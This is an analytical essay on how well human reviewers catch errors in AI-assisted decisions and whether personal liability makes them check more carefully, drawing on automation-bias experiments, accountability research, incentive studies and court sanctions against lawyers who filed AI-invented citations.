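# Individual liability and human oversight as responses to AI-assisted decisions

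## What a human reviewer catches and misses

Organisations use AI to help decide matters such as who gets a loan, a job interview or a medical treatment. The law can respond to the risk of wrong decisions in two ways. It can require human review, in which a person sees the AI's individual outputs and can accept, change or reject them before they take effect. Or it can impose individual liability, under which a named person, and not only their employer, faces a sanction such as a fine, a ban or prison if the decisions cause harm, whether or not that person saw the individual case.

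Requiring human review helps when the reviewer corrects the wrong outputs and leaves the others alone. To correct a wrong output, the reviewer has to pay attention to the case instead of passing it through with the rest of the queue, and the file has to contain the information that exposes the error. The reviewer then has to notice the error, be willing to override the AI, and have the employer's permission to do so. A loan officer who notices that the software misread a payslip may still let the error stand, knowing that every override counts against a monthly target.

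The catch rate is the share of the AI's errors that a reviewer finds and corrects. It is the product of four probabilities, each taken only over the cases that survived the step before:

catch rate = P(attends) × P(has the information) × P(sees the error) × P(overrides)

Suppose a reviewer attends to 90% of the files that contain an error, 80% of those files include the information needed to spot it, the reviewer notices the error in 70% of these, and acts on 80% of the errors noticed. Although each rate is at least 70%, together they mean that the reviewer stops only about 40% of errors, and the other 60% reach the applicant. Even if the reviewer noticed every error that could be spotted from the files they attended to, the share stopped would rise only to about 58%, because the losses at the other three steps would remain.

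Review has an opposing cost, the false override, in which the reviewer rejects an output that was correct. Take 1,000 decisions of which the AI gets 50 wrong. The reviewer above corrects 20 of the 50. If the same person also rejects 2% of the 950 correct outputs, 19 new errors appear, and all that work has brought the total from 50 down to 49. In general, review lowers the number of errors only if

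c × e > f × (1 − e)

where e is the AI's error rate, c the catch rate and f the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects. With e at 5% and c at 40%, f has to stay below 2.1%. If the AI improves until it errs once in a hundred cases, the ceiling on f drops to 0.4%. The same reviewer, working exactly as well as before, can turn from a help into a hindrance because the machine got better. This count treats all errors alike. A wrongful refusal and a bad loan differ in cost, so the balance in money may come out differently.

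*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out design principles that match the four steps fairly closely. Reviewers should know that they may override the system, should train on cases known to be wrong, should see the system's confidence and limits when they decide, and should face no career penalty for overriding where the employer measures throughput.

### Omission and commission errors

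Psychologists were studying these failures in cockpits long before lenders and hospitals bought machine-learning systems. They use the term automation bias for the tendency to rely on an automated system's output, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking other evidence. This bias can lead to an omission error, in which a person misses a problem because the system raised no alert, or a commission error, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the system without checking it or despite evidence against it. A bank clerk makes an omission error by approving a forged application because the fraud screen didn't flag it, and a commission error by refusing a sound applicant because the system recommended refusal.

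The psychologist Linda Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s, measured what people catch and miss by testing 80 undergraduates on a simple flight simulator. The students kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to prompt the students for six and gave a wrong prompt for six others. Skitka had warned the students with the aid that it could fail in both ways, and that the gauges and the map were always right.

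Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events for which it gave no prompt, a catch rate of 59%. Students without it missed 0.18 of the same six, a catch rate of 97%. Students with the aid did worse when its prompts were wrong. They followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong prompts, a catch rate of 35%, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one followed none.

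Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 for those without it. They gave about eleven more correct responses than the other group on the 88 events where the aid worked properly, and about six fewer on the twelve where it failed. Anyone who cites this experiment against automation should also cite the overall scores. The experiment is evidence against the idea that a person working with an imperfect system will catch most of its failures.

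The students guessed that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so excessive trust in it does not explain the result. Those who felt they could offload responsibility onto the aid made more errors of both kinds. This correlation is relevant to whether holding reviewers accountable would change how they check.

Skitka also tested whether people make commission errors because they never look at the other evidence or because they look at it and discount it. She gave 70 students a written emergency in which the flight computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges indicated the other, and she told them how reliable each source was. With both sources presented side by side, the students followed the more reliable one and showed no bias towards the computer. Skitka concluded that people mostly fail to look at the other evidence, since discounting it should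 have produced the bias here too. The students had no joystick to steer and no time limit, so the conclusion holds best for reviewers whose problem is workload.

Adding a second reviewer did not reduce either type of error when Skitka tested 144 students, 48 working alone and the rest in 48 two-person crews. In theory it should help, because if two reviewers each miss 40% of errors independently, both should miss the same error only 16% of the time. Across all conditions, participants averaged 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of six. Adding the word "Verify" to each prompt had no effect, and telling students that they must verify had no reliable effect. Students who had learned about the two error types by name averaged 2.59 commission errors, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training, but nothing Skitka tried reduced omission errors.

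The crew members did not check independently. They shared a screen, and the co-pilot also had a stack of multiplication problems to work through. But second signatures in offices tend to work in a similar way, since the second signatory sees the first one's conclusion and has other work waiting.

### Teachers, annotators and loan officers

One objection to studies of students on a simulator is that professionals would do better. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested this in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* with 1,339 working teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a piece of student work already marked 5 out of 10, beside a list showing whether each of five answers was right or wrong. The mark was either too harsh, for work that deserved an 8, or too lenient, for work that deserved a 2. The researchers randomly told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others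 that an AI had, then asked every teacher for their own mark.

The study measured how far each teacher's mark was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points off. In the harsh version, the average distance was 1.38 points when the mark under review was labelled as a colleague's and 1.58 when it was labelled as an AI's. The raw difference is about 14%, and it rises to 22%, the study's headline figure, after adjustment for the teachers' characteristics. In the lenient version, the label made no detectable difference. Teachers under 51, those with higher degrees and those confident with technology deferred most to the harsh AI mark, which ought to worry employers who plan to choose their most tech-minded staff as reviewers.

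The label had a modest effect, a fifth to a third of a point on a ten-point scale. More importantly, the teachers left about half of a three-point error uncorrected on average, under either label. They did so even though the checklist had all but given them the right answer, so the second and third steps of review took little effort, and no queue hurried them. Much of what is called automation bias may be deference to whatever answer is already on the page. If the direction of the label's effect carried over to lending or benefits, an AI's unduly strict decisions would be the ones more likely to get past a reviewer, and those are the decisions that hurt the applicant.

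*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), since published in the Harvard Data Science Review, reports an experiment in which 2,784 online workers checked figures that an AI had supposedly copied from companies' greenhouse-gas tables. In fact, the researchers had planted the errors by hand. Each worker saw ten tables, and the last seven counted towards the score, four with a wrong figure and three with a correct one.

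The catch rate depended heavily on the type of error. Workers caught 82% of mistyped figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong row or year of the table. They caught 31% of the errors that could be found only by understanding the reporting rules, which were printed at the bottom of every screen. In one table, 79% of the workers rejected a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who did not know two ways of accounting for purchased electricity. The same lack of knowledge therefore let errors through and led workers to override correct figures. A single catch rate for a review process hides these differences, since reviewers may catch nearly all typing mistakes but very few misapplied rules, the kind of error that ends up in court.

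Beck and colleagues also required half the workers to type in the correct value whenever they flagged an error. These workers caught fewer errors but also made fewer false overrides, so overall accuracy was nearly unchanged (68% with the requirement, 66% without, and no difference after controlling for workers' characteristics). A 75 pence bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers had no effect, but it was too small to be a serious test of incentives. Attitude to AI was the best predictor of performance. Workers who had said in a survey a week earlier that they were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also made more false overrides.

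More than half of the scored figures in this experiment were wrong, an error rate no employer would tolerate in a working system. By the inequality above, sceptics do better than other reviewers when errors are that common. If the AI were right 99 times in 100, the same sceptics' extra false overrides could easily outnumber the extra errors they caught.

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 bank and human-resources staff in Italy and Germany to choose between real applicants in twelve pairs each. Some participants decided alone, some had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some had advice from a "generic" AI that favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told participants using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them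 to discriminate, but these participants followed its advice as often as the others followed the fair AI's.

These people had the information, and in a sense they had seen the error, but they did not act on it. The researchers paid them according to how well their chosen applicant performed, and the generic model predicted performance somewhat better than the fair one. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put the company's interest ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Overrides were also biased, because staff who used the fair AI departed from it to suit their own preferences. As a result, the fair AI reduced gender bias but left nationality bias in place. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the official summary of the work, recommends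 written guidance on overrides, continuous monitoring of outcomes, and giving each decision-maker data on their own record.

### When the AI is better than its reviewer

A single experiment's result can depend on its particular task or participants, so pooled results are useful. The largest pool is *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a meta-analysis in which AI agents find and read new studies and update the estimates. By October 2026 it covered 1,955 measured effects from 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people working alone. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the pair did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. An earlier meta-analysis by the same team, published in 2024 and based almost entirely on other studies and older systems, found the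 same pattern, with a shortfall of 0.23.

*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which a person alone was right 55% of the time, an AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. The AI improved the person's accuracy by 14 points, but the pair was four points less accurate than the AI alone. An organisation that already runs the AI and is deciding whether to add a reviewer should compare the pair with the AI alone. Advocates of "AI plus human judgement" usually compare it with the person alone.

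*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that in the 2024 data, human-AI pairs beat both partners working alone when the human was the better judge, but usually fell short of the AI alone when the AI was better. The arithmetic of false overrides predicts this pattern. It may not carry over to review, because results varied enormously between experiments and most of them tested people using an AI to do a task rather than deciding whether to pass or stop its finished output.

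People may correct more of an AI's errors when they work with it interactively than when they only judge its finished output. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that people who worked with an AI interactively improved by 16 to 24 percentage points, with gains even on questions the AI could not solve alone. In a second dataset, where the AI only gave advice, the pairs gained nothing on the cases the AI got wrong. Most legally required review resembles the second arrangement, since the person receives a finished output and approves or rejects it. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise found better results where the human and the AI handled different parts of the task, although they warn that this is an association that controlled experiments would have to confirm.

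### Time and volume

People in all of these experiments had time to look, but working reviewers may have very little. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, from internal documents, that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had flagged mismatches between diagnosis and treatment, and the doctors signed off the refusals in batches. Cigna disputed the account and described the software as simple sorting technology. A doctor cannot open a file in 1.2 seconds, so at that speed the probability of attending to the case is close to zero. Because the catch rate is the product of the probabilities of each step, it is also close to zero, however good the doctor.

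Spending more time on a case does not necessarily make a reviewer more accurate. Workers in the experiment by Beck and colleagues spent 48 seconds on a typical table, and the raw correlation between time taken and accuracy was close to zero. After controlling for personal characteristics, slower workers caught more errors but also made more false overrides. A regulator can reasonably ask how long reviewers spend on each case, since one second is too short for a real review, but an answer of two minutes does not establish that the review was effective.

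The best long-run record of what happens when reviewers can't keep up with the volume of work comes from software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged. The company met the target in ten months, and by then AI had written about 90% of the changes.

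The volume of code changes grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written human comment, the best sign that somebody had read the code, fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month and handled the extra load by approving twice as many changes without comment. As human review declined, automated reviewers' coverage rose from 19% of changes to 84%.

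The decline in human review did not visibly lead to more breakage. The share of changes that developers later reverted fell slightly, and AI-written changes did not lead to an unusual number of follow-up fixes. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and it counts against the view that less human reading must mean more failures. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught what people used to catch, the developers who directed the AI had already checked its work, or many of the old reviews never caught much.

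Reverts are a coarse measure, though. The authors acknowledge that reverts miss defects nobody has noticed yet, service incidents, and code that works but is hard to maintain. Software is also a limited guide to other kinds of decisions, because software teams run automatic tests, and a bad change is usually noticed and can be undone in minutes. When a lender wrongly refuses a loan, the applicant goes elsewhere or goes without, and the lender may never learn of the error.

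### Whether review lends cover to bad systems

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) argues that human oversight can be worse than none, even if reviewers catch a minority of the errors. He surveyed 41 laws, bills and official guidance documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does, so a person's involvement makes the use of the algorithm lawful.

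Green reads most research as indicating that people cannot reliably do what these policies ask of them. He concludes that the policies legitimise algorithms without fixing them. An agency that would have had to defend a faulty tool on its merits can instead point to the official who has the last word. Vendors and senior managers can pass the blame down to a junior employee, and the public gets a false sense of security. The EDPS (2025), the data-protection supervisor for the EU's own institutions, similarly holds that adding a human does not in itself ensure better outcomes and should not serve to deflect accountability.

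The second stage depends on the first, which is open to challenge. Reviewers who catch few errors in an experiment with no training and a poor screen might catch more under better conditions. Skitka's training cut commission errors by about a third. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, an image classification experiment, 93% of people warned about AI errors reported noticing some, against 81.6% of those not warned. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group flag errors and another correct them, so that nobody saves effort by staying quiet. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI that explained its outputs.

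Still, such measures have a mixed record. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that separately measured over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting right advice). It counts seven in which the design change helped, five in which it made things worse and six with no clear effect. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, so they offer little evidence of what a trained credit officer would do with a better screen. On this evidence, each organisation has to test whether a new design helps its own reviewers.

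Selective review, which sends people only the cases where they are likely to add something, has a stronger rationale. HIIG, a Berlin research institute that studied credit decisions, sees a need for human judgement mainly in ambiguous cases. In the earlier example of 1,000 decisions with 50 errors, suppose the AI's confidence score picks out 200 doubtful cases containing 30 of the errors. With five times as long for each file, the reviewer might catch 60% of those 30, or 18. If false overrides are more common among hard cases, at 5%, they would add about nine errors. The total would then fall from 50 to 41, compared with 49 when the reviewer checked everything. These numbers are invented, but they show both the benefit of selective review and its drawback, which is that nobody looks at the 20 errors the AI made with confidence. Those may include systematic errors, such as a rule misapplied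 to every self-employed applicant, which only a random sample of the "easy" cases would reveal.

Green would not object to much of this. He would keep human oversight but require agencies to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, show evidence that their proposed oversight works, and obtain public review and approval before they start. The remaining disagreement is about whether the organisation has measured its catch rate or only assumed it. A lender can measure it without much difficulty by slipping files with known errors into the ordinary queue and counting how many come back corrected. It can do the same with sound files to count false overrides.

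### Skill that fades with disuse

A catch rate measured in the first month may not last. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article from July 2026, argues that people need expertise to judge an AI's work but keep that expertise by doing the work themselves, so they lose practice once the AI takes over. A lawyer who has spent two years checking AI-drafted contracts may become worse at noticing a missing clause. As the system improves, reviewers get less practice and see fewer of the errors that would keep them alert.

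The article argues that a loss of skill is plausible but does not measure it. Budzyń and colleagues reported one measurement in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. They studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopy. In examinations performed without the AI, the share in which the doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% after. The study was observational, and the patients in the two periods may have differed, so it supports the worry but does not prove that using AI caused the decline.

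The usual model for a remedy is the practice of requiring pilots to fly by hand at intervals to maintain their skills. The World Economic Forum article proposes that institutions similarly be responsible for having office workers work without the system at regular intervals, instead of leaving this to personal diligence. Work is slower during these periods, and the employer must accept the reviewers' own errors. But the employer also gets a current measure of how well its reviewers judge cases unaided, which it needs to determine whether they are still better than the AI at anything.

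## Whether being answerable makes a reviewer check more carefully

The students in Skitka's simulator who felt they could leave responsibility to the automated aid made more errors of both kinds. That correlation suggests making reviewers accountable, so that they expect to justify their decisions to someone and to face consequences if their justification is poor.

Accountability can clearly improve two of the four steps that make up a catch rate: attention to the case and willingness to override. It cannot supply information missing from the file, such as a payslip, and it helps a reviewer see an error only when the problem is a lack of effort rather than a lack of knowledge. In the earlier example, perfect attention and perfect willingness to override would raise the catch rate from 40% to 56%, so even a reviewer trying as hard as possible would miss the other 44% of errors.

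Accountability may also discourage overrides. A reviewer who rejects a correct output bears the blame alone, while one who approves a wrong output can share it with the machine. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, describe a worry among ethicists that officials who fear punishment for departing from an algorithm will rely on it too much. Doing so could be rational. Suppose the AI errs in 20% of cases and the reviewer, working alone, in 10%. Deferring to the AI doubles the errors, but if the reviewer is blamed more than twice as much for a solo error as for a shared one, deferring still brings less blame overall.

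### Answering for the process or for the outcome

Psychologists had run many experiments on accountability before anyone tested it on users of automation. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed them in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and found that accountability can weaken a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. The effect depends heavily on what people must answer for. Under process accountability, they answer for how they reached a decision, such as which documents they opened and why they gave one fact more weight than another. Under outcome accountability, they answer for whether the decision turned out right, however they reached it. A credit officer has process accountability if a manager reads the notes on each file, and outcome accountability if the officer's bonus depends on how many approved loans default.

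Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people think most self-critically when they learn, before forming a view, that they will have to explain it to a well-informed audience whose opinion they don't know. The audience should also care about accuracy and process, and have a legitimate reason to ask. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

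The audience's opinion matters because people can adopt it instead of working out their own. *Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* reports an experiment in which people who knew their audience's view moved towards it. Those who did not know it tried to anticipate objections, and those already committed to a position spent most of their effort defending it. Few reviewers of AI outputs work under the favourable conditions. They can usually guess what their employer thinks of the system, since the employer bought it, and anyone who has approved several hundred similar files has those decisions to defend.

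Working professionals also take this shortcut. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting about advertising copy in which accountability sometimes led real agency staff to stress what was acceptable to the people they answered to, at the expense of the most accurate information.

The experiments only partly support the common view that process accountability works better than outcome accountability. In the three studies in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment* (2011), process accountability produced better judgements when each piece of information added to the total, but not when the meaning of one piece depended on the others. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* found no benefit in either kind of task. The only effect of having to justify a judgement was that people were less confident in it.

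In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers describe how each kind of accountability goes wrong. Process accountability can become a ritual in which staff put their effort into looking rigorous. Outcome accountability punishes people for bad luck and tempts them to manipulate the measure. Division managers at the food company H. J. Heinz earned bonuses only if earnings rose every year, so they shifted the dates of shipments to produce the rises. A reviewer whose pay depended on an error score could similarly improve it by choosing easy files.

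Tetlock and Mellers also point out that where good and bad cases look alike, pressure cannot help a person tell them apart. It can only change which mistake the person prefers to make. The earlier reviewer left 49 errors in 1,000 decisions. If accountability makes this reviewer quicker to reject, so that the catch rate rises from 40% to 60% and false overrides from 2% to 5%, the total rises to about 68. If the reviewer instead reads more carefully and catches 60% with false overrides still at 2%, the total falls to 39. An experiment that counts only missed errors would show the same improvement in both cases.

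### Students and pilots in simulated cockpits

Skitka, the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and their research group ran the first experiments on accountability and automation. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) tested two groups of participants in a simulated cockpit. Participants who felt accountable for their accuracy or performance were significantly less prone to automation bias. Because this result concerns how accountable people felt, it may reflect conscientious people both feeling more accountable and checking more.

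In a 2000 experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick assigned students to different forms of accountability. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors than students who were not accountable for anything. Other forms of accountability did not reduce errors in this way. An employer that holds reviewers to a daily quota makes them accountable for speed, and this experiment gives no reason to expect that to improve their checking.

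Professionals responded differently from students. In *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) reported the work on students alongside an experiment on commercial pilots, who flew simulated flights in a modern cockpit where the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, whatever the experimenters had told them.

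Perhaps pilots already feel so answerable for their passengers' lives that an experimenter's instruction adds nothing. In that case, accountability might still help in jobs with a weaker professional culture. Or perhaps the careful pilots were careful people in general, and no instruction would have made the others careful. The researchers looked for this link only after the main comparison had failed, so the experiment cannot show which explanation is right.

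The pilots also tended to "remember" seeing expected cues that had not been there. This is a problem for process accountability, which often relies on people's own accounts of what they checked. A reviewer may sincerely describe a check that never happened, so an employer needs the system's logs to know which documents the reviewer opened.

A later experiment by Shah and Bliss, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, had a clearer result. In it, 52 undergraduates did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less accurate aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those held accountable. Accountability seems to have helped students avoid the additional errors that the worse aid would have caused. Both aids were far less accurate than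 anything a lender would knowingly use, and 52 people is a small sample for four conditions.

### Telling recruiters that they are responsible

Many employers address accountability only by telling staff, in a policy or on the screen, that the final decision is theirs. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested such a reminder on people selecting job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. One group received general information about the system, another learned that it could make errors, and another learned that they were responsible for the decision. The researchers also varied how heavily the dashboard summarised the applicants' data.

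People who had learned about possible errors checked more, but those reminded of their responsibility did not, which surprised the researchers. Participants who checked more also chose more suitable applicants. The reminder came with no interview or penalty, so it was closer to a sentence in a staff handbook than to liability. Even so, the comparison suggests that people lacked a reason to doubt the output more than they lacked a sense of duty.

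Seeing an AI make mistakes may not lead reviewers to check it more carefully. In Beck and colleagues' experiment on greenhouse-gas figures, some workers began with three wrong AI suggestions in a row and others with three correct ones, and both groups handled the remaining seven tables about equally well. Some workers may not have noticed that the early suggestions were wrong.

### Paying people to think for themselves

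Experiments with money come closer to liability, because they change what a reviewer gains or loses. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, begin with a model of a rational reviewer who can accept the AI's answer or work the case out alone. The reviewer accepts if

P(AI right) ≥ P(reviewer right) − λ / (γ + β)

where λ is the cost of the effort, γ the reward for a correct decision and β the penalty for a wrong one. Suppose a reviewer would be right 90% of the time and the AI is right 80% of the time. If the effort costs £2 and the reward and penalty together come to £10, the reviewer accepts any AI that is right at least 70% of the time, and so accepts this one. If the reward and penalty come to £100, the threshold rises to 88% and the reviewer does the work.

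In the model, individual liability increases β, which is a reason to expect it to help. But if the AI is more accurate than the reviewer, no penalty, however large, makes independent work worthwhile, and a reviewer who fears the penalty has good reason to defer. The model omits a third option, checking the AI's reasoning against the file, which may take less effort and be more accurate than starting afresh.

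Holstein and colleagues then tested a different remedy, a bonus for correct independent work. They gave 180 online participants five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. Participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or chose one themselves. Each of the three payment schemes had 60 participants and a maximum payout of £1.80.

| | Flat pay | Bonus on every image | Bonus where the AI was unsure |
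|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for a correct answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Extra if the participant solved it alone | None | 3p | 6p |
| Share of AI answers accepted outright | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Overall accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Accuracy where the AI usually beats people | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

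The bonuses greatly reduced reliance. Outright acceptance fell by 1.59 standard deviations with a bonus on every image and by 1.34 with the targeted bonus. Accuracy changed little, falling by 0.10 standard deviations with a bonus on every image and rising by 0.09 with the targeted bonus. Holstein and colleagues report both accuracy changes as highly significant, but with 60 people in a group, differences of that size would ordinarily be impossible to tell from chance. The gain of about seven points on the images where people usually beat the AI is more interesting, but at 0.25 standard deviations it also needs confirming in a larger sample.

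Some of the fall in reliance was faked. Participants offered a bonus on every image often chose to "solve" the image and then submitted the AI's answer. The rate of such matching answers was 45%, compared with 17% under flat pay and 32% with the targeted bonus. Some of these participants had no doubt reached the same answer honestly, but others wrote that they submitted the AI's answer for the money. Reviewers who must document an independent assessment could likewise copy the AI's conclusion into their own notes.

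The targeted bonus also slowed people down and increased their mental load. Based on the average figures, participants gave about 15.4 correct answers in five minutes under this scheme, compared with 16.3 under flat pay. An employer using the bonus would get slightly better decisions but fewer of them in the same time.

Beck and colleagues suggest that their small bonus may have had no effect because the task was hard and people were already doing their best. Other experiments with pay found opposite effects on how much people used advice. In *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues (2026) had almost 1,500 participants estimate prices with an algorithm's advice. Those whose pay depended on their own performance or on a contest with others relied on the algorithm more than those on fixed pay. Greiner and colleagues note that in experiments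 from 1986 and 1990, people given incentives worked harder and ignored useful advice.

The model is consistent with the newer result if participants thought the algorithm estimated prices better than they did. Higher stakes then encourage them to defer to it, which is good or bad depending on whether it does estimate them better.

Making errors easier to see may work better than raising the stakes, because it lowers λ. People seldom agree with an answer they know is wrong, even without the threat of a penalty. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports an exploratory comparison of several kinds of explanation, in which participants' average rate of overreliance was zero with the kind that made the AI's mistakes most obvious.

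An experiment under way at IIMB, an Indian business school, bears more directly on blame. In *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, participants forecast demand for a product, and the researchers separately vary how much participants trust an AI tool and how accountable they are for its errors. The trial began in October 2025 and is due to run until December 2027.

### From the laboratory to the office

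The sums at stake in these experiments were small. Participants in the photograph experiment earned an average of 81 pence in performance pay, while a professional may face damages or a ban. If the model is right, real liability should produce more checking than any of these bonuses did. It should also produce more defensive behaviour, such as following the machine's recommendation or refusing every doubtful applicant, which experiments that reward correct answers do not measure.

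Accountability probably helps less in an office than it appears to in experiments, because researchers plant so many errors. A reviewer whose AI errs once in a hundred cases has to stay alert through long runs of correct outputs, and nobody has tested whether accountability keeps people alert for that long. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two published accountability experiments on automation and noted that nobody knew how long the effects last.

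Wilkins also observed that in earlier work the experimenter had been present as an authority figure, whereas few reviewers work under constant supervision. He had 40 people play a computer game with an automated partner and told half of them to expect an interview afterwards. The two groups shared resources differently and had different scores, so expecting an interview apparently affected how people played even without a supervisor in the room. The groups did not differ significantly in how ready they felt to justify their decisions.

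A reviewer who weighs up the risk will also discount a penalty by the chance of not being found out. An experimenter who plants an error knows who missed it and can say so the same afternoon, but a bad loan may take years to default, and a wrongful refusal may never come to light. A £10,000 penalty with a one in 1,000 chance of discovery has an expected cost of £10, which in the example above was too little to make checking worth the effort.

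## What happens when lawyers, doctors and auditors sign for their work

A lawyer who signs a court filing, a doctor who signs a diagnosis and an audit partner who signs off a company's accounts are each both the reviewer and the person who must answer for any harm. Each sees the individual case and can lose money, reputation and, at worst, permission to practise over it. Their records show how personal liability works when the stakes are far higher than the 75 pence bonus offered in the laboratory.

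### Lawyers and invented citations

In American federal courts, a lawyer has to sign every filing made for a client. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the signature certifies that the signer has made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. The duty falls on the signer whether the draft came from a junior colleague or a chatbot. In December 2025 a judge in Mississippi cited this duty when she ordered a lawyer to pay over $20,000 for invented cases and quotations, as Bloomberg Law's *Mississippi Lawyer to Pay $20,000, Take CLE for AI Missteps* (2025) reported. The judge strongly suspected that the lawyer had used AI.

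An invented citation is easier to find than most errors in AI-assisted decisions. It includes a case name, a court and a page number, so anyone with access to a legal database can look it up in a minute or two. The opposing side has good reason to do so, and the signature identifies who is responsible. If personal liability makes people check an AI's work anywhere, it ought to make lawyers check citations.

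The first well-known case was Mata v. Avianca, decided in New York in June 2023. A passenger was suing an airline, and one of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to look for precedents. Schwartz was not admitted to that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing without checking the cases. At least six of the decisions it cited did not exist. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin's public database of court decisions on AI fabrications, records that the lawyers at first stood by the citations and supplied copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly for failing as gatekeepers and for defending the fake cases after they were challenged.

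The case made headlines around the world, but many more followed. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, put the database's total at 2,334 cases worldwide in late November 2026. Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, reported 11 American cases in 2023, 37 in 2024, 524 in 2025 and 668 in 2026 up to 27 July.

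### What the sanctions cost

Most of these cases end without a fine. Langham counted monetary sanctions in 97 of the 524 American cases from 2025, most often between $1,000 and $5,000, and 59 referrals to disciplinary bodies. Those totals include cases in which people represented themselves. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, went through the database file in October 2026 and found 587 American cases involving a lawyer. Only 158 of them had a dollar amount, and 116 had a professional sanction. The median amount was $3,000, and the largest was about $110,000, in an Oregon case. Some amounts include the other side's legal fees as well as penalties.

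The most severe sanctions affect a lawyer's ability to work. In June 2026 a federal appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes an Alabama case that ended with more than $55,000 in fees and a recommendation that the state bar find the lawyer incompetent to practise. The European Court of Human Rights banned a Romanian lawyer over a submission full of inaccuracies and citation mistakes (So, 2026, *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use*).

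A typical fine is too small by itself to make checking worthwhile. Suppose that checking every citation in a brief takes two hours at $300 an hour, that one unchecked brief in 20 contains an invented case, and that half of those cases are discovered. A $3,000 fine then has an expected cost of $75 per brief, while the checking costs $600. Checking saves the lawyer money only if being caught costs more than $24,000. These numbers are hypothetical, but with any similar numbers, most of the deterrence has to come from the threat of suspension, lost clients and embarrassment.

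Some of those consequences outlast the original case. In 2025, a Wyoming judge sanctioned a lawyer at the American firm Morgan & Morgan over eight non-existent cases. The lawyer later asked to appear in a court in another state. According to AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle*, the judge there brought up the Wyoming case and said the lawyer had not shown that he had learned from it.

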